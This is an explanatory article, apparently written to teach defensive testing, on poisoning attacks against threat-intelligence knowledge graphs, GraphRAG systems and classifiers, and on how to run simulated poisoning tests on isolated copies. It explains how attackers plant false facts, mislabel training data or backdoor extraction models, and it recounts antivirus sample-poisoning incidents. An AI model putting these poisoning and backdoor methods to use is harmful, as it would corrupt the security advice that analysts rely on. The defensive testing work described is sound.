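# Poisoning attacks on threat-intelligence graphs and classifiers, and how to test resilience to them

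## Threat-intelligence graphs and how poisoned data reaches them

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their tools and methods, and the software flaws they exploit. Security teams collect it to guide defence. Much of it is prose in vendor reports, security blogs, news articles and social media posts. To make the prose searchable, a team can store its content as a knowledge graph, a database whose nodes are things such as malware, flaws and remedies and whose links are the relations between them. Teams also train classifiers on this material, and some now let AI agents query it. In a poisoning attack, someone plants false data in such a system or tampers with one of its models so that the system misses a threat, raises false alarms or recommends the wrong remedy. A resilience test repeats these attacks on a safe copy of the system and measures the damage.

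The simplest item of threat intelligence is the indicator of compromise, a trace such as the network address of an attacker's server or the hash (a digital fingerprint) of a malicious file. Organisations describe indicators in the STIX format, send STIX data to each other over the TAXII protocol, and often share indicators through the MISP framework. Indicators go stale fast because attackers can change them quickly. Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal (2026), in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG*, estimate that an attacker can change a file hash in under an hour by recompiling and a network address in a day or two, while redesigning the whole method of attack can take months. Indicator formats also lose the connections between indicators. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, give the example of a report in which a macro in a Word document downloads a second program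 from a website. The usual STIX output keeps the web address and the file name but drops the step that joins them. A graph can keep that step, which is the main reason for building one.

### One report on its way into the graph

*False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) combines the designs of earlier systems into one pipeline with five stages: collection, analysis by AI models, monitoring and validation, threat scoring, and action. A security company's blog post about Mirai, malware that takes over routers and cameras by logging in with factory-set passwords, would pass through all five stages.

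At the collection stage, software fetches text from blogs, social media, vendor reports and vulnerability databases. Some teams accept only a list of trusted sources, but such lists go out of date, and attackers can compromise a trusted source. Open sources can also give earlier warning. Shafee and colleagues cite earlier work in which security-relevant tweets appeared up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed the flaw. Teams therefore tend to keep using open sources, even though anyone can post there.

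A relevance classifier then separates security text from everything else, and it can rely heavily on vocabulary. Shafee and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an invented notice about a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module". The notice includes a fake flaw number and a rating of 10/10 but describes a harmless upgrade. RCE normally stands for remote code execution, one of the worst kinds of flaw, so a classifier that relies on surface cues will accept the notice as security text.

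The next step is extraction, and in recent research systems language models have largely replaced hand-written grammar rules for this. *CTINEXUS*, by Cheng, Bajaber and colleagues, describes a way to extract facts without training a model. The software finds the annotated reports most similar to the new one and puts them into the prompt as worked examples, along with the permitted types of entity and relation. The language model then returns each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. From the Mirai post it might return (Mirai, targets, BusyBox), where BusyBox is a bundle of small Unix tools common on cheap connected devices.

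The new facts must then be connected to each other and to the graph. One report on the Akira ransomware used "the Trojan", "the ransomware Trojan" and "the ransomware" for the same program. The CTINEXUS software assigns each entity a type, then merges entities of the same type that are close enough in meaning. If the result is still in separate fragments, it takes the best-connected node of each fragment and prompts the model to infer the likely relation between them. In the Akira case, this added a link between the Akira group and the Trojan it uses, which no sentence states outright. This step makes graphs more useful, but it could also give a planted node links that its author never wrote.

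On 150 reports from ten platforms, Cheng and colleagues measured an F1 score of 87.65% for extracting triples. (F1 combines precision, the share of extracted facts that are correct, with recall, the share of the text's facts that the system finds.) Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRID*, ran the same software on 249 articles from five collections and found that it did much worse on long texts. It again scored about 88% on articles from its own collection, which average 191 tokens (word pieces), but 48% on malware reports averaging 6,632 tokens, and 68.66% overall. Their own extractor, a model with four billion parameters trained for the job, did about equally well, with 84.62% precision and 64.91% recall. Even without an attacker, roughly one in seven of the facts it extracted was wrong, and it missed about a third of the facts in the texts. A language model graded the results and agreed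 with human reviewers 86% of the time. Anyone testing for poisoning needs to measure this background error first to avoid attributing it to an attack.

Some systems check facts before storing them. Kim and colleagues extract entities first, then relations among those entities only, and then match each item to a formal schema, which defines the allowed types of entity and how they may connect. If an assignment breaks the schema, the software sends the violation back to the language model and tries again until the output conforms or the retries run out. This catches a malware family filed as a person, but not a false remedy for Mirai, which fits the schema just as a true one does. Huang and colleagues instead require the article's text to support every fact, but a false article passes this check too because its text supports the false claims.

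Once the facts are in the graph, analysts query it, detection models draw on it and, most recently, language models write from it. Kabra and colleagues applied GraphRAG, a method in which a language model answers questions from a graph built out of documents, to a report on the hacking group APT28. They had the model write a plan for hunting the group on a company's network. The same model wrote a second plan from passages retrieved by similarity. After they replaced every address, domain and file hash in the report, 100% of the detections in the graph-based plan still worked, compared with 29% in the other. This test used only one report. Nine further comparisons pointed the same way, but the wording of the prompt mattered almost as much as the graph. Results like these explain why teams would want their AI tools to use a graph, but a false fact in the graph then goes straight into the plan.

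### A small example graph

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, use an example small enough to work by hand. Slightly adapted, it has five facts:

- (Mirai, targets, BusyBox)
- (Mirai, launches, DDoS)
- (Mirai, has remedy, credential reset)
- (BrickerBot, targets, BusyBox)
- (BrickerBot, launches, PDoS)

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many hijacked machines flood a target with traffic. In a permanent denial-of-service (PDoS) attack, malware such as BrickerBot wrecks the device it infects. Resetting the device's password helps against Mirai, a DDoS botnet, but not against BrickerBot.

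An analyst who sees suspicious activity asks how to deal with the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks. In logical form, the query asks for every remedy *r* such that some malware *m* satisfies

(*m*, targets, BusyBox) ∧ (*m*, launches, DDoS) ∧ (*m*, has remedy, *r*).

The system works it out from the two things the analyst knows:

1. Follow "targets" backwards from BusyBox, which gives Mirai and BrickerBot.
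2. Follow "launches" backwards from DDoS, which gives Mirai.
3. Keep what the two results share: Mirai.
4. Follow "has remedy" from Mirai, which gives credential reset.

This exact method fails when a link is missing. If the extractor had missed (Mirai, launches, DDoS), the second step would have returned nothing, and such gaps are common with recall around 65%. Many reasoning systems therefore give every node an embedding, a list of numbers learned so that related items fit together geometrically. They compute an embedding for the query by running the same four steps as operations on these numbers, then return the nearest node. The system can then answer despite a missing link, but the answer no longer rests on any single stored fact.

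### Poisoning and evasion

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might label Mirai reports as irrelevant and add them to the relevance classifier's training set. After the next round of training, the classifier would discard real Mirai reports.

In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model rather than the data, by altering either its weights (the numbers set by training) or the updates that several organisations combine to build a shared model. A tampered extractor could omit the remedy from any report containing a phrase the attacker chose, and handle every other report correctly.

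Graph poisoning means adding, changing or deleting facts in the graph. If an attacker adds (BrickerBot, has remedy, credential reset) to the five facts above, an analyst who asks about BrickerBot gets advice that does not work. The damage starts with the next query, even if no model is retrained. If the team later retrains its embeddings on the altered graph, the false fact also becomes poisoned training data.

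Evasion leaves training data, weights and graph alone and changes only the input to a finished model. Shafee and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem. Given a trained classifier *f* and a text whose true label is *y*, the attacker looks for an altered text *x̂* that maximises

Loss(*f*(*x̂*), *y*),

where the loss grows as the classifier's output moves away from the truth. They add the condition that *x̂* should stay close to the original, because heavy rewriting is easier to notice.

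Graph queries are open to a similar attack, which Xi and colleagues call query misguiding. For example, BrickerBot's author adds the ability to launch DDoS attacks to the malware. The analyst observes BusyBox and DDoS, runs the query above, and gets "credential reset" for a BrickerBot infection. The attack leaves the graph unchanged, and all five of its facts are true.

Whether an attack is only evasion or also poisoning depends on what happens to the text after the classifier accepts it. Fooling the relevance classifier with a fabricated notice is evasion. If the extractor then adds facts from the notice to the graph, the attack has also poisoned the graph, and if someone adds the notice to the training set under the wrong label, it has poisoned the training data. Shafee and colleagues treat evasion as the step that makes the other attacks possible. Testers therefore need to log which component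 changed and when, since one text can cause several kinds of failure at different times.

### Where an attacker can get in

Poisoned data can enter the pipeline at five points. What an attacker can achieve at each one depends on their goals, knowledge and budget, and a test plan has to specify all three in advance.

| Entry point | Stage | What the attacker does | Kind of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
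| Open sources | Collection | Publishes false reports or posts | Graph; data, if the texts become training material |
| Shared feeds | Collection | Submits misleading samples or indicators for others to pass on | Data and graph |
| Analyst feedback | Validation and retraining | Gets false items confirmed, or true ones rejected | Data |
| Downloaded models | Classification, extraction, answering | Publishes or swaps in a tampered model | Model |
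| Database write access | Storage | Edits facts directly | Graph |

Open sources are the easiest for an attacker to poison. Shafee and colleagues describe scammers on web forums who claim major data breaches and offer "fresh" stolen data that turns out to be fake or recycled. News outlets repeat the claims, and threat feeds pick them up before anyone has checked them. The scammers are mostly looking for buyers, not trying to poison the feeds, but their example shows that false claims can reach the feeds this way.

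An attacker can poison shared feeds by causing third parties to mislabel samples. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed experimentally how to insert tiny malicious patterns into harmless programs so that antivirus engines flag the programs. Other people use the engines' verdicts to label their training data, so the attacker can mislabel that data without having access to it.

Attackers can also poison data less conspicuously through analyst feedback, without breaking into the system. Some systems retrain on analysts' verdicts on the pipeline's output, and an analyst facing a flood of plausible false alarms will get some of them wrong.

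Downloaded models have become more common because teams want to combine public reports with their own incident records without sending those records to an outside company. Kim and colleagues found that a locally run model kept 99.2% of the best commercial model's performance at assigning types to entities, and 97.8% for relations. Kabra and colleagues ran three downloaded models on one machine, to embed the text, write the plan and grade it. A tampered copy of any of these would run inside the pipeline as a fully trusted component. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, documents a related case. For five days in December 2022, people who installed the preview version of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit, could receive a malicious package with the same name as a genuine component. That package stole files and did not alter models, but a tampered model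 could be distributed the same way.

Anyone with write access to the database can bypass every upstream check. For instance, Kim and colleagues' system can export its finished graph as a file for import into Neo4j, a graph database, and anyone who can write to that database can change a remedy after validation. The closest recorded incident in *ATLAS* concerns Clearview AI, a face-recognition company whose misconfigured code repository let an outside researcher register an account and find production credentials and keys to cloud storage. MITRE describes the tampering this access would have allowed but does not report that any occurred.

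### What has happened outside the laboratory

Confirmed poisoning of a threat-intelligence platform rarely becomes public, as Shafee and colleagues acknowledge, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. The best-documented real cases involve antivirus companies and the malware samples they share. In those cases, companies accepted a claim because another company had made it. None of the cases involves a threat graph, but graphs inherit the same weakness.

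Most of them ran through VirusTotal, a Google service that scans submitted files with many antivirus engines and shares the results with the industry. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab set out to show that rivals were copying its verdicts. According to ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a competitor's account, Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, wrote fake detections for ten of them and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Ten days later, by Kaspersky's count, up to 14 other vendors were flagging some of those ten files. ESET pointed out that several of those vendors had flagged only one or two.

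Three years later, Microsoft found someone doing this in earnest. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes about 300 clean files into which an unknown party had inserted fragments of malware signatures, the patterns antivirus products use to recognise malware. The sender submitted them to VirusTotal through the anonymity network Tor. Many vendors flagged the files and passed them on. Microsoft's automation then built a signature from the clean part of a doctored file, so the signature also matched legitimate code. About 2,000 junk files followed from late April, and two crafted files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory that rates antivirus products. Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for signs that anyone had used the technique to cause deliberate harm, and found six suspicious events but no conclusive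 evidence.

A public quarrel over who was behind the attacks began in August 2015, when Reuters published accusations by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees. According to the text carried by iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they said that for more than ten years the company had doctored common software to look infected and sent it to VirusTotal so that rivals' products would delete good files. They also said that its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false", acknowledged only the 2010 experiment, which it had made public itself, and said that it too had been a victim. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky (2015) wrote that in November 2012 his company's products had wrongly flagged the Steam game client, the Mail.ru game centre and the Chinese messaging program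 QQ. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both firms had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted shared detections. His account is consistent with the experiment Kaspersky admits to, but doesn't settle whether the company went further.

The poisoning itself is well established. Microsoft has first-hand data on it, and AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Avast staff also found a large range of doctored network drivers. The claim that Kaspersky was responsible comes from two unnamed people. Reuters stated that it had no evidence linking the company to the most concrete incident, in which Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined customers' printer software in March 2013.

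Writers on machine learning are more likely to meet the case that MITRE lists as "VirusTotal Poisoning" and dates to 2020. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many of the samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code between 74% and 98% similar. Someone had produced mutants by running a real sample through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Most of the mutants would not run, yet several vendors began to classify them as the ransomware. MITRE also states that the mutants poisoned the data from which models learn to recognise the family. The case is decent evidence that junk samples can acquire a malware label in the wild, but the evidence that they harmed a classifier is thin, because MITRE's entry names no culprit, cites no published report and gives no measurement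 of any model before or after.

Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false alarms of this kind had become much rarer, partly because companies had stopped taking competitors' verdicts on trust. Automation may bring some of that trust back. In June 2026, VirusTotal (2026) described an interface for AI agents and two experimental plugins built on it. These are intended to let agents use its reputation data in their own decisions, instead of leaving it for a person to check later.

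## Planning a simulated poisoning test

A simulated test provides the before-and-after comparison missing from MITRE's account of the VirusTotal samples. The tester poisons one copy of the system as an attacker would, then compares it with an unpoisoned copy.

### The procedure

1. Name the decision to protect. "Which remedy will an analyst apply to malware that targets BusyBox?" is narrow enough to test. "Is the graph secure?" is not.
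2. Choose the attacker. Write down the attacker's goal, knowledge, entry point and poisoning budget.
3. Freeze a copy of the data and models. Save the source texts, the graph, the model weights, the prompts, the software versions and the settings, with a hash of every file.
4. Record clean performance by running all the test reports and queries through the frozen copy.
5. Inject the poison at several budgets, starting each time from a fresh copy.
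6. Retrain or rebuild. Classifiers and embeddings need retraining. If the poison is a fabricated report, the extractor has to read it and the merging step has to run again.
7. Measure how often the attack succeeded and how much clean performance fell. Log what got through each stage of the pipeline.
8. Repeat with defences on, first one at a time and then together.
9. Restore. Delete the poisoned copies and check the hashes of the originals.

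Yingyan He (2026) followed much the same order in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The test used LightRAG, an open-source GraphRAG program that retrieves text passages along with facts from an automatically built graph, to answer questions about UK building regulations. Though the subject is very different, a fabricated document enters the graph much as it would enter a threat graph, and a wrong stair width is as easy to score as a wrong malware remedy. The work is a master's thesis on a single system, so it is more useful as a worked plan than as evidence about threat graphs.

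He's experience shows a difficulty with step 3. The language model ran on its developer's servers, and on 10 September 2026 the developer put a newer model behind the same name. He had built the index a few days earlier, so the older model extracted the facts and the newer one answered all the questions. A tester can't freeze a hosted model, so the best substitute is to record the version the service reports and run attacks and controls close together in time.

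The logging in step 7 was also useful, because someone who had logged only the final answers might have defended the wrong stage of the system. With one false passage per question, the system cited that passage in all 225 poisoned answers, but the attack succeeded in only 16% of answers in one half of the benchmark and 11% in the other. With five passages, the figures were 22% and 27%. Retrieval had already succeeded every time with one passage, so the extra passages must have worked in some other way. They raised the false passages' share of the cited references from about 22% to 42%.

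Step 8 can require many rebuilds. Three defences, each on or off, give 2³ = 8 combinations. Testing each combination at three budgets plus a clean run, with five random seeds for each, takes 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 rebuilds for one attacker. He reduced the number of rebuilds by running all eight combinations against only one of the attacks, at one budget.

### Why the test runs on a copy

The test should run on an isolated copy because analysts would act on false remedies planted in the live system. A platform that shares indicators over TAXII or MISP could also send the test data to partners, who couldn't tell it was a test. The doctored files that Microsoft traced in 2013 reached an independent laboratory's test set in a similar way. The copy therefore needs its own storage, and its outgoing feeds need to be switched off.

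Testers should discard the poisoned copy after the test rather than try to clean it, because poison is harder to remove than to add. Once the merging step has joined a planted node to a real one, deleting the fabricated report may leave the merged node and its inferred links in place. MITRE warns that poisoned training data can continue to affect a trained model after the data is deleted.

Testing on a copy also makes it easier to tell which changes the attack caused, because a live graph takes in new reports every day and those may change its answers too. He ran each attack on a separate copy of the index and used a script to check that the clean originals never changed. He also released the questions and scripts but withheld the poison passages.

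### Specifying the attacker

A claim that a system is resilient to poisoning means little unless the tester specifies the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, among other things.

Poisoning goals fall into three groups. General degradation makes the whole system unreliable, for instance by causing so many false alarms that analysts stop reading them. Early poisoning attacks on worm detectors (2006) and spam filters (2008) had this goal. A targeted attack causes errors on a few chosen items, such as every report about one ransomware group. A backdoor causes errors only when the input contains a trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, general degradation usually shows up in routine performance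 figures. Targeted attacks and backdoors may barely change those figures, so they need their own test sets.

Papers define attack terms differently. Xi and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if it makes chosen queries return any wrong answer, and reserve "backdoor" for attacks that force one particular answer whenever a query contains a chosen pattern. A test plan should therefore state what counts as success rather than rely on the label.

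The simulated attacker's knowledge can range from full to none. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model's design and settings. This is rarely realistic, but it gives the tester something close to a worst case. A black-box attacker may be able to send queries and see the answers, but knows little or nothing else. Most threat-intelligence attackers probably fall in between, because much of the material in the graph is public. They can collect the same blogs and vulnerability databases, build a surrogate (a stand-in for the target), and use it to prepare the poisoned data. MITRE points out that some of this preparation happens offline, where the defender can do little to interfere.

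To simulate partial knowledge, Xi and colleagues deleted facts at random from the target graph and gave the attacker the rest as a surrogate. For the cyber-threat graph, the surrogate kept 70% of the facts by default. Varying that share shows how much secrecy protects the graph. Their attacks worked about as well at 70% as at 100%, but weakened sharply below 50%. Random deletion only approximates a real attacker's knowledge, because the real gaps would be concentrated in the team's private incident records. A real attacker's surrogate might also contain material the team never collected.

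The entry point determines the attacker's capabilities. NIST lists six: control of training data, control of the model, control of test inputs, control of source code, query access, and a limit on control over labels. The label limit matters a great deal for malware data. In a clean-label attack, the attacker submits the sample but someone else labels it, as when antivirus engines label files on a sharing platform. An attacker who has compromised an outside labelling company, a route listed in MITRE's *Data* entry, can change the labels directly. Backdoors usually require control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker must plant the trigger and then use it.

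Testers should inject the poison where the attacker would. Suppose that of 100 fabricated reports, the relevance classifier accepts 60, the extractor produces the planted fact from 45, and 18 end up changing an answer. The attack succeeds 18% of the time. A tester who wrote the same 45 facts straight into the database would have measured 18 out of 45, or 40%. That figure is right for an intruder with write access, but too high for an attacker who can only publish a blog. The total should include attacks that fail at any stage. For example, when building graph poison for 150 questions, He could not do so for 7 and counted them as failures.

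The plan should give the poisoning budget as both a count and a share of the data. The cyber-threat graph that Xi and colleagues used has about 996,000 facts, so 100 false ones make up 0.01%. He's budget of "five passages per question" came to 375 passages in an index of 850 text chunks, because the attack poisoned 75 questions at once. An attacker with a single target would add far fewer. Testing mid-sized budgets is also useful, because more poison does not always do more damage. Xi and colleagues found that some attacks were less effective with 200 false facts than with 50 to 100, probably because the false facts interfered with each other.

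A complete specification of the attacker fits in a sentence or two. For example, an outsider can publish up to 20 blog posts in a month, has 70% of the graph's facts but none of its models, and wants queries about BusyBox malware to return "credential reset". If the attacker also knows about the defences, the plan should list what they know, because an adaptive attack is a separate and harder test.

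Standard identifiers make results easier to compare. The NIST codes below come from Vassilev and colleagues, and the others from the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS*.

| What the attacker changes | NIST class | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or labels | General degradation (NISTAML.013), targeted (.024), backdoor (.023, or .021 if clean-label) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) |
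| Model weights or updates | Model poisoning (.011 for degradation, .026 for chosen errors, .051 through a supplier) | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) |
| Documents that a language model retrieves | Outside NIST's definition of poisoning | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) |
| Stored data, to waste analysts' time and trust | No separate class | Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) |

NIST has reported an error on page x of the document by Vassilev and colleagues. That page is part of the index of codes, so it's safer to copy codes from the section headings. A bigger problem, shown in the third row, is that NIST defines poisoning as an attack during training, which leaves out graph poisoning without retraining. The closest match for that is "RAG Poisoning". RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from retrieved material, and GraphRAG is one version of it. Whichever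 scheme the codes come from, the attack still needs to be described in words.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

Vassilev and colleagues describe some poisoning attacks as bilevel, or two-level, optimisation: one optimisation problem sits inside another. Let *D* be the clean training data, *P* the poison, *b* the budget and θ the model's weights. The defender trains on everything that has arrived, without knowing which part is poison:

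θ\*(*P*) = arg min over θ of Loss(θ; *D* ∪ *P*)

The attacker chooses the poison, knowing that this training will follow:

maximise Score(θ\*(*P*)) over all *P* with |*P*| ≤ *b*

The attacker picks the data, the defender trains on it, and the attacker's score depends on how the trained model behaves. How the score is measured depends on the attacker's goal. For general degradation, it is the model's error on ordinary inputs. For a targeted attack, it is the error on the chosen items, and for a backdoor, it is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target answer. A careful attacker also subtracts a penalty for damage elsewhere, since visible damage makes an investigation more likely. Xi and colleagues include this penalty in their attack, with a weight λ that sets how much the attacker cares about leaving other queries unaffected.

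A toy relevance classifier illustrates both levels. It counts the security terms in a report and accepts the report if the count exceeds a threshold. Training sets the threshold halfway between the average counts of the irrelevant and relevant examples. If the irrelevant examples have counts of 1, 2 and 3 and the relevant ones 6, 7 and 8, the averages are 2 and 7 and the threshold is 4.5. The attacker wants the classifier to discard a new Mirai report with a count of 6, and can add examples with a count of 8 labelled "irrelevant".

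- One poisoned example raises the irrelevant average to 14/4 = 3.5 and the threshold to 5.25.
- Two raise the average to 22/5 = 4.4 and the threshold to 5.7.
- Four raise the average to 38/7 ≈ 5.43 and the threshold to about 6.2, and the classifier discards the Mirai report.

The attacker did not directly edit the Mirai report or the threshold. The example also shows why testers should try several budgets. With two poisoned examples, the attack appears to fail completely. With four, the classifier rejects the Mirai report and all other reports with a count of 6, collateral damage that a careful attacker would try to avoid.

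With a real model, the attacker cannot work this out by hand. Scoring one candidate set of poison exactly requires training the model once, and the number of possible sets is enormous, so attackers take shortcuts. They can flip labels without optimising anything, although degrading the model's general performance this way may take a lot of poison. If they have enough access, they can use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the data would affect the result. Or they can solve the problem on a surrogate model and hope the poison transfers to the target, which according to Vassilev and colleagues is the most popular method for general degradation under partial knowledge. None of these shortcuts is guaranteed to find the best poison, so the damage in a test is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same budget could do. A failed attack may only mean that the tester chose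 a poor shortcut.

The same structure applies to a graph, except that if no model is retrained, the inner step is rebuilding the graph. Extraction, merging and indexing turn *D* ∪ *P* into a new graph, and the attacker's score depends on the answers drawn from that graph. In model poisoning, the attacker may skip the inner problem by editing θ directly.

### Measures

For a classifier, everything starts from four counts. Suppose that 1,000 untargeted reports include 200 relevant ones. True positives are relevant reports that the classifier accepts, and false negatives are relevant ones it discards. False positives are irrelevant reports it accepts, and true negatives are irrelevant ones it discards. The numbers here are invented:

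| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 150 |
| False negatives | 20 | 50 |
| False positives | 40 | 48 |
| True negatives | 760 | 752 |
| Precision | 180/220 = 81.8% | 150/198 = 75.8% |
| Recall | 180/200 = 90% | 150/200 = 75% |
| F1 | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| False positive rate | 40/800 = 5% | 48/800 = 6% |

Precision is the share of accepted reports that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant reports that the classifier accepts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant reports that the classifier accepts. When most reports are irrelevant, even a 5% false positive rate can mean that nearly one in five accepted reports is a false alarm.

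The loss of clean performance is the difference between the two columns on the measure the plan names. F1 falls from 85.7% to 75.4%, a loss of 10.3 percentage points. Accuracy, the share of all reports classified correctly, falls only from 94% to 90.2%, although the classifier misses 50 relevant reports instead of 20.

The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs or queries that produce the attacker's intended result. If a poisoned classifier discards 37 of 50 Mirai reports that contain a trigger phrase, the rate is 37/50 = 74%. But the clean classifier might have discarded 4 of the 50 anyway, or 8%, so the attack accounts for at most 66 percentage points. Some testers count only the reports that the clean classifier got right. If the same 4 are among the 37, that gives 33/46, or about 72%. Either method is defensible as long as the plan states which one it uses.

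The definition of success has to match the attacker's goal. In one study, an answer counted as a success for the attacker only if it lacked the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal. By that standard, the text attack with five passages succeeded in 22% to 27% of answers, but the correct value was missing from about 60%. The 60% figure is the relevant one if the attacker only wants to hide the right remedy.

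Refusals can make a defence look much better than it is. Suppose a defended system refuses 75 of 100 poisoned queries and answers the other 25 correctly. Its attack success rate is zero and its accuracy on answered queries is 100%, yet it helped the analyst only a quarter of the time. This happened in experiments by He, where one defence checked each answer against its citations. Every combination of defences that included this check refused 69% to 80% of poisoned queries and lowered accuracy on the clean index by up to 74 points. Test results should therefore include the refusal rate alongside the attack success rate, and an accuracy figure that counts refusals as wrong.

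Graph queries usually return a ranked list, so they need ranking measures. For each query, the reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the correct answer. If four queries put the correct remedy in positions 1, 2, 4 and 10, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1)/4 ≈ 0.46. HIT@K is the share of queries with a correct answer among the first *K* results. In this example, HIT@5 is 3/4 = 0.75 and HIT@1 is 1/4 = 0.25. HIT@5 may be enough if an analyst reads the whole list, but HIT@1 matters more if software acts on the top result automatically.

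MRR and HIT@5 can also measure the attack if they track the rank of the target answer instead of the correct one. If the target answer moves from positions 20, 25, 50 and 100 to 1, 1, 2 and 4, its MRR rises from 0.03 to about 0.69 and its HIT@5 from 0 to 1. Xi and colleagues chose target answers that the clean system ranked low. For remedy queries, the target answer's HIT@5 was 0.04 before the attack, so few hits after the attack would be due to chance.

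Measuring clean performance on a graph requires a wide set of queries. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* that attackers can affect distant nodes by altering a few, because many graph models compute each node's representation from its neighbours'. A tester who checks only queries near BusyBox could miss a change in the advice about an unrelated flaw.

### Controls

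A poisoned model may do worse than the original because of randomness in training or in a language model's answers, rather than the poison. The basic control is to retrain the system with the same code and no poison, and compare the poisoned version with both this clean version and the original.

In He's tests, the results for 8 of 72 questions changed between batches after only a restart. In a paired comparison on those questions, a difference of five could be statistically significant, so ordinary variation was larger than the smallest attack effect the test could detect. To address this, He ran controls in the same batch as the attacks wherever a restart could confuse the comparison.

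Running the test with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, shows how much results vary from run to run. Ideally the tester varies the seeds for both training and poison selection, since an attack may work only with one lucky set of false facts. In one test, the tester could not set the randomness of the hosted model, so he asked each question three times and used the majority result for the main statistical tests. Three repeats are enough to reveal unstable answers but too few to estimate the variation well. Confidence intervals around the final figures show the remaining uncertainty.

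A control with the same number of random errors separates the effect of the attacker's choices from that of ordinary extraction mistakes. If 50 random false facts lower MRR by 0.01 and 50 chosen ones lower it by 0.12, the attacker's choice of facts accounts for 0.11 of the drop. The random facts should obey the graph's schema and attach to the same nodes as the poison, or they will be too weak a control. Tests with fabricated reports also need a control with the same number of harmless reports, of the same length, because adding text can change what a system retrieves even if the text is true.

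Xi and colleagues instead compared their method with two older attacks, adapted to use the same number of false facts. That comparison shows whether the new attack is better than the older ones. It doesn't replace a comparison with random errors, which shows how much damage can occur without an attacker.

Testing on held-out target queries shows whether an attack works beyond the examples used to design it. If the goal is to corrupt all queries about BusyBox malware, the attacker should prepare the poison with some of them and the tester should score it on others. Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of the split. In one experiment, 150 questions were divided into two halves of 75, with questions about related provisions kept together. While one half was under attack, the other served as a control within the same index. An attack on one exact question doesn't need this split, but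 its success doesn't show whether it would work on other wordings.

The tester should fix the criteria beforehand: the main measure, the budgets, the number of runs, the exclusions and the result that would count as a pass. In one test, the tester registered ten hypotheses on 4 October 2026, before the first attack. One predicted that poisoning the graph's relations would work better than poisoning text passages, but poisoning relations succeeded 22 times out of 150, against 33 for text passages. Because the prediction was on record, nobody could change it unnoticed to fit the result. The tester later amended the plan, but dated each change and made it before the run it affected.

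### Public tools and what they leave out

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that IBM released in 2018, is the natural starting point for testing the classifiers. It includes poisoning and backdoor attacks, as well as defences that check for suspicious training samples, and it works with most common machine-learning frameworks. Many of its poisoning attacks come from research on images, where an attacker can alter a pixel slightly. Adapting them to malware files or threat reports takes extra work because the changes must not break the file or report.

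DeepRobust, a tool from Michigan State University, covers images and graphs. Its graph attacks mostly add or delete links so that a neural network misclassifies nodes. But links in a threat graph have types, such as "targets" in (BrickerBot, targets, BusyBox) and "launches" in (BrickerBot, launches, PDoS). A tool that ignores these types cannot plant a false "has remedy" fact or score a query with several steps.

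Dioptra, NIST's test platform, runs and tracks experiments. The tester supplies data, attacks, defences and measures as plug-in components, and the platform stores the settings and results so that others can repeat the run. Dioptra suits the procedure above well, but the tester still has to supply the graph attack.

None of the three had a ready-made attack on typed facts or multi-step graph queries in releases up to 2024, so newer versions are worth checking before writing one. A team testing a threat graph will probably need to write at least three pieces of code: one to inject facts or reports at a chosen entry point, one to rebuild the graph, and one to score the queries.

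MITRE (2026) is also developing code that simulates attacks on AI systems. It plans to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its platform for automating simulated attacks on computer networks. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, in which hidden instructions hijack the language model. A poisoning test could use the same automation, but it also needs to rebuild the graph or retrain the classifier between the attack and the measurement.

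## Poisoned training data in threat classifiers

Attackers keep changing their malware and methods, so security teams have to keep retraining the classifiers that detect them. Much of the new training data comes from outsiders, and an attacker who can add to it may be able to change what the next classifier lets through. The attacker can get samples labelled wrongly, craft samples that harm the classifier even when labelled correctly, or plant a backdoor.

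### How poisoned samples move the decision boundary

A decision boundary separates the inputs that a classifier puts in one class from those it puts in the other. The toy relevance classifier's boundary is 4.5 security terms, halfway between the average for the irrelevant examples (1, 2 and 3 terms) and the average for the relevant ones (6, 7 and 8 terms).

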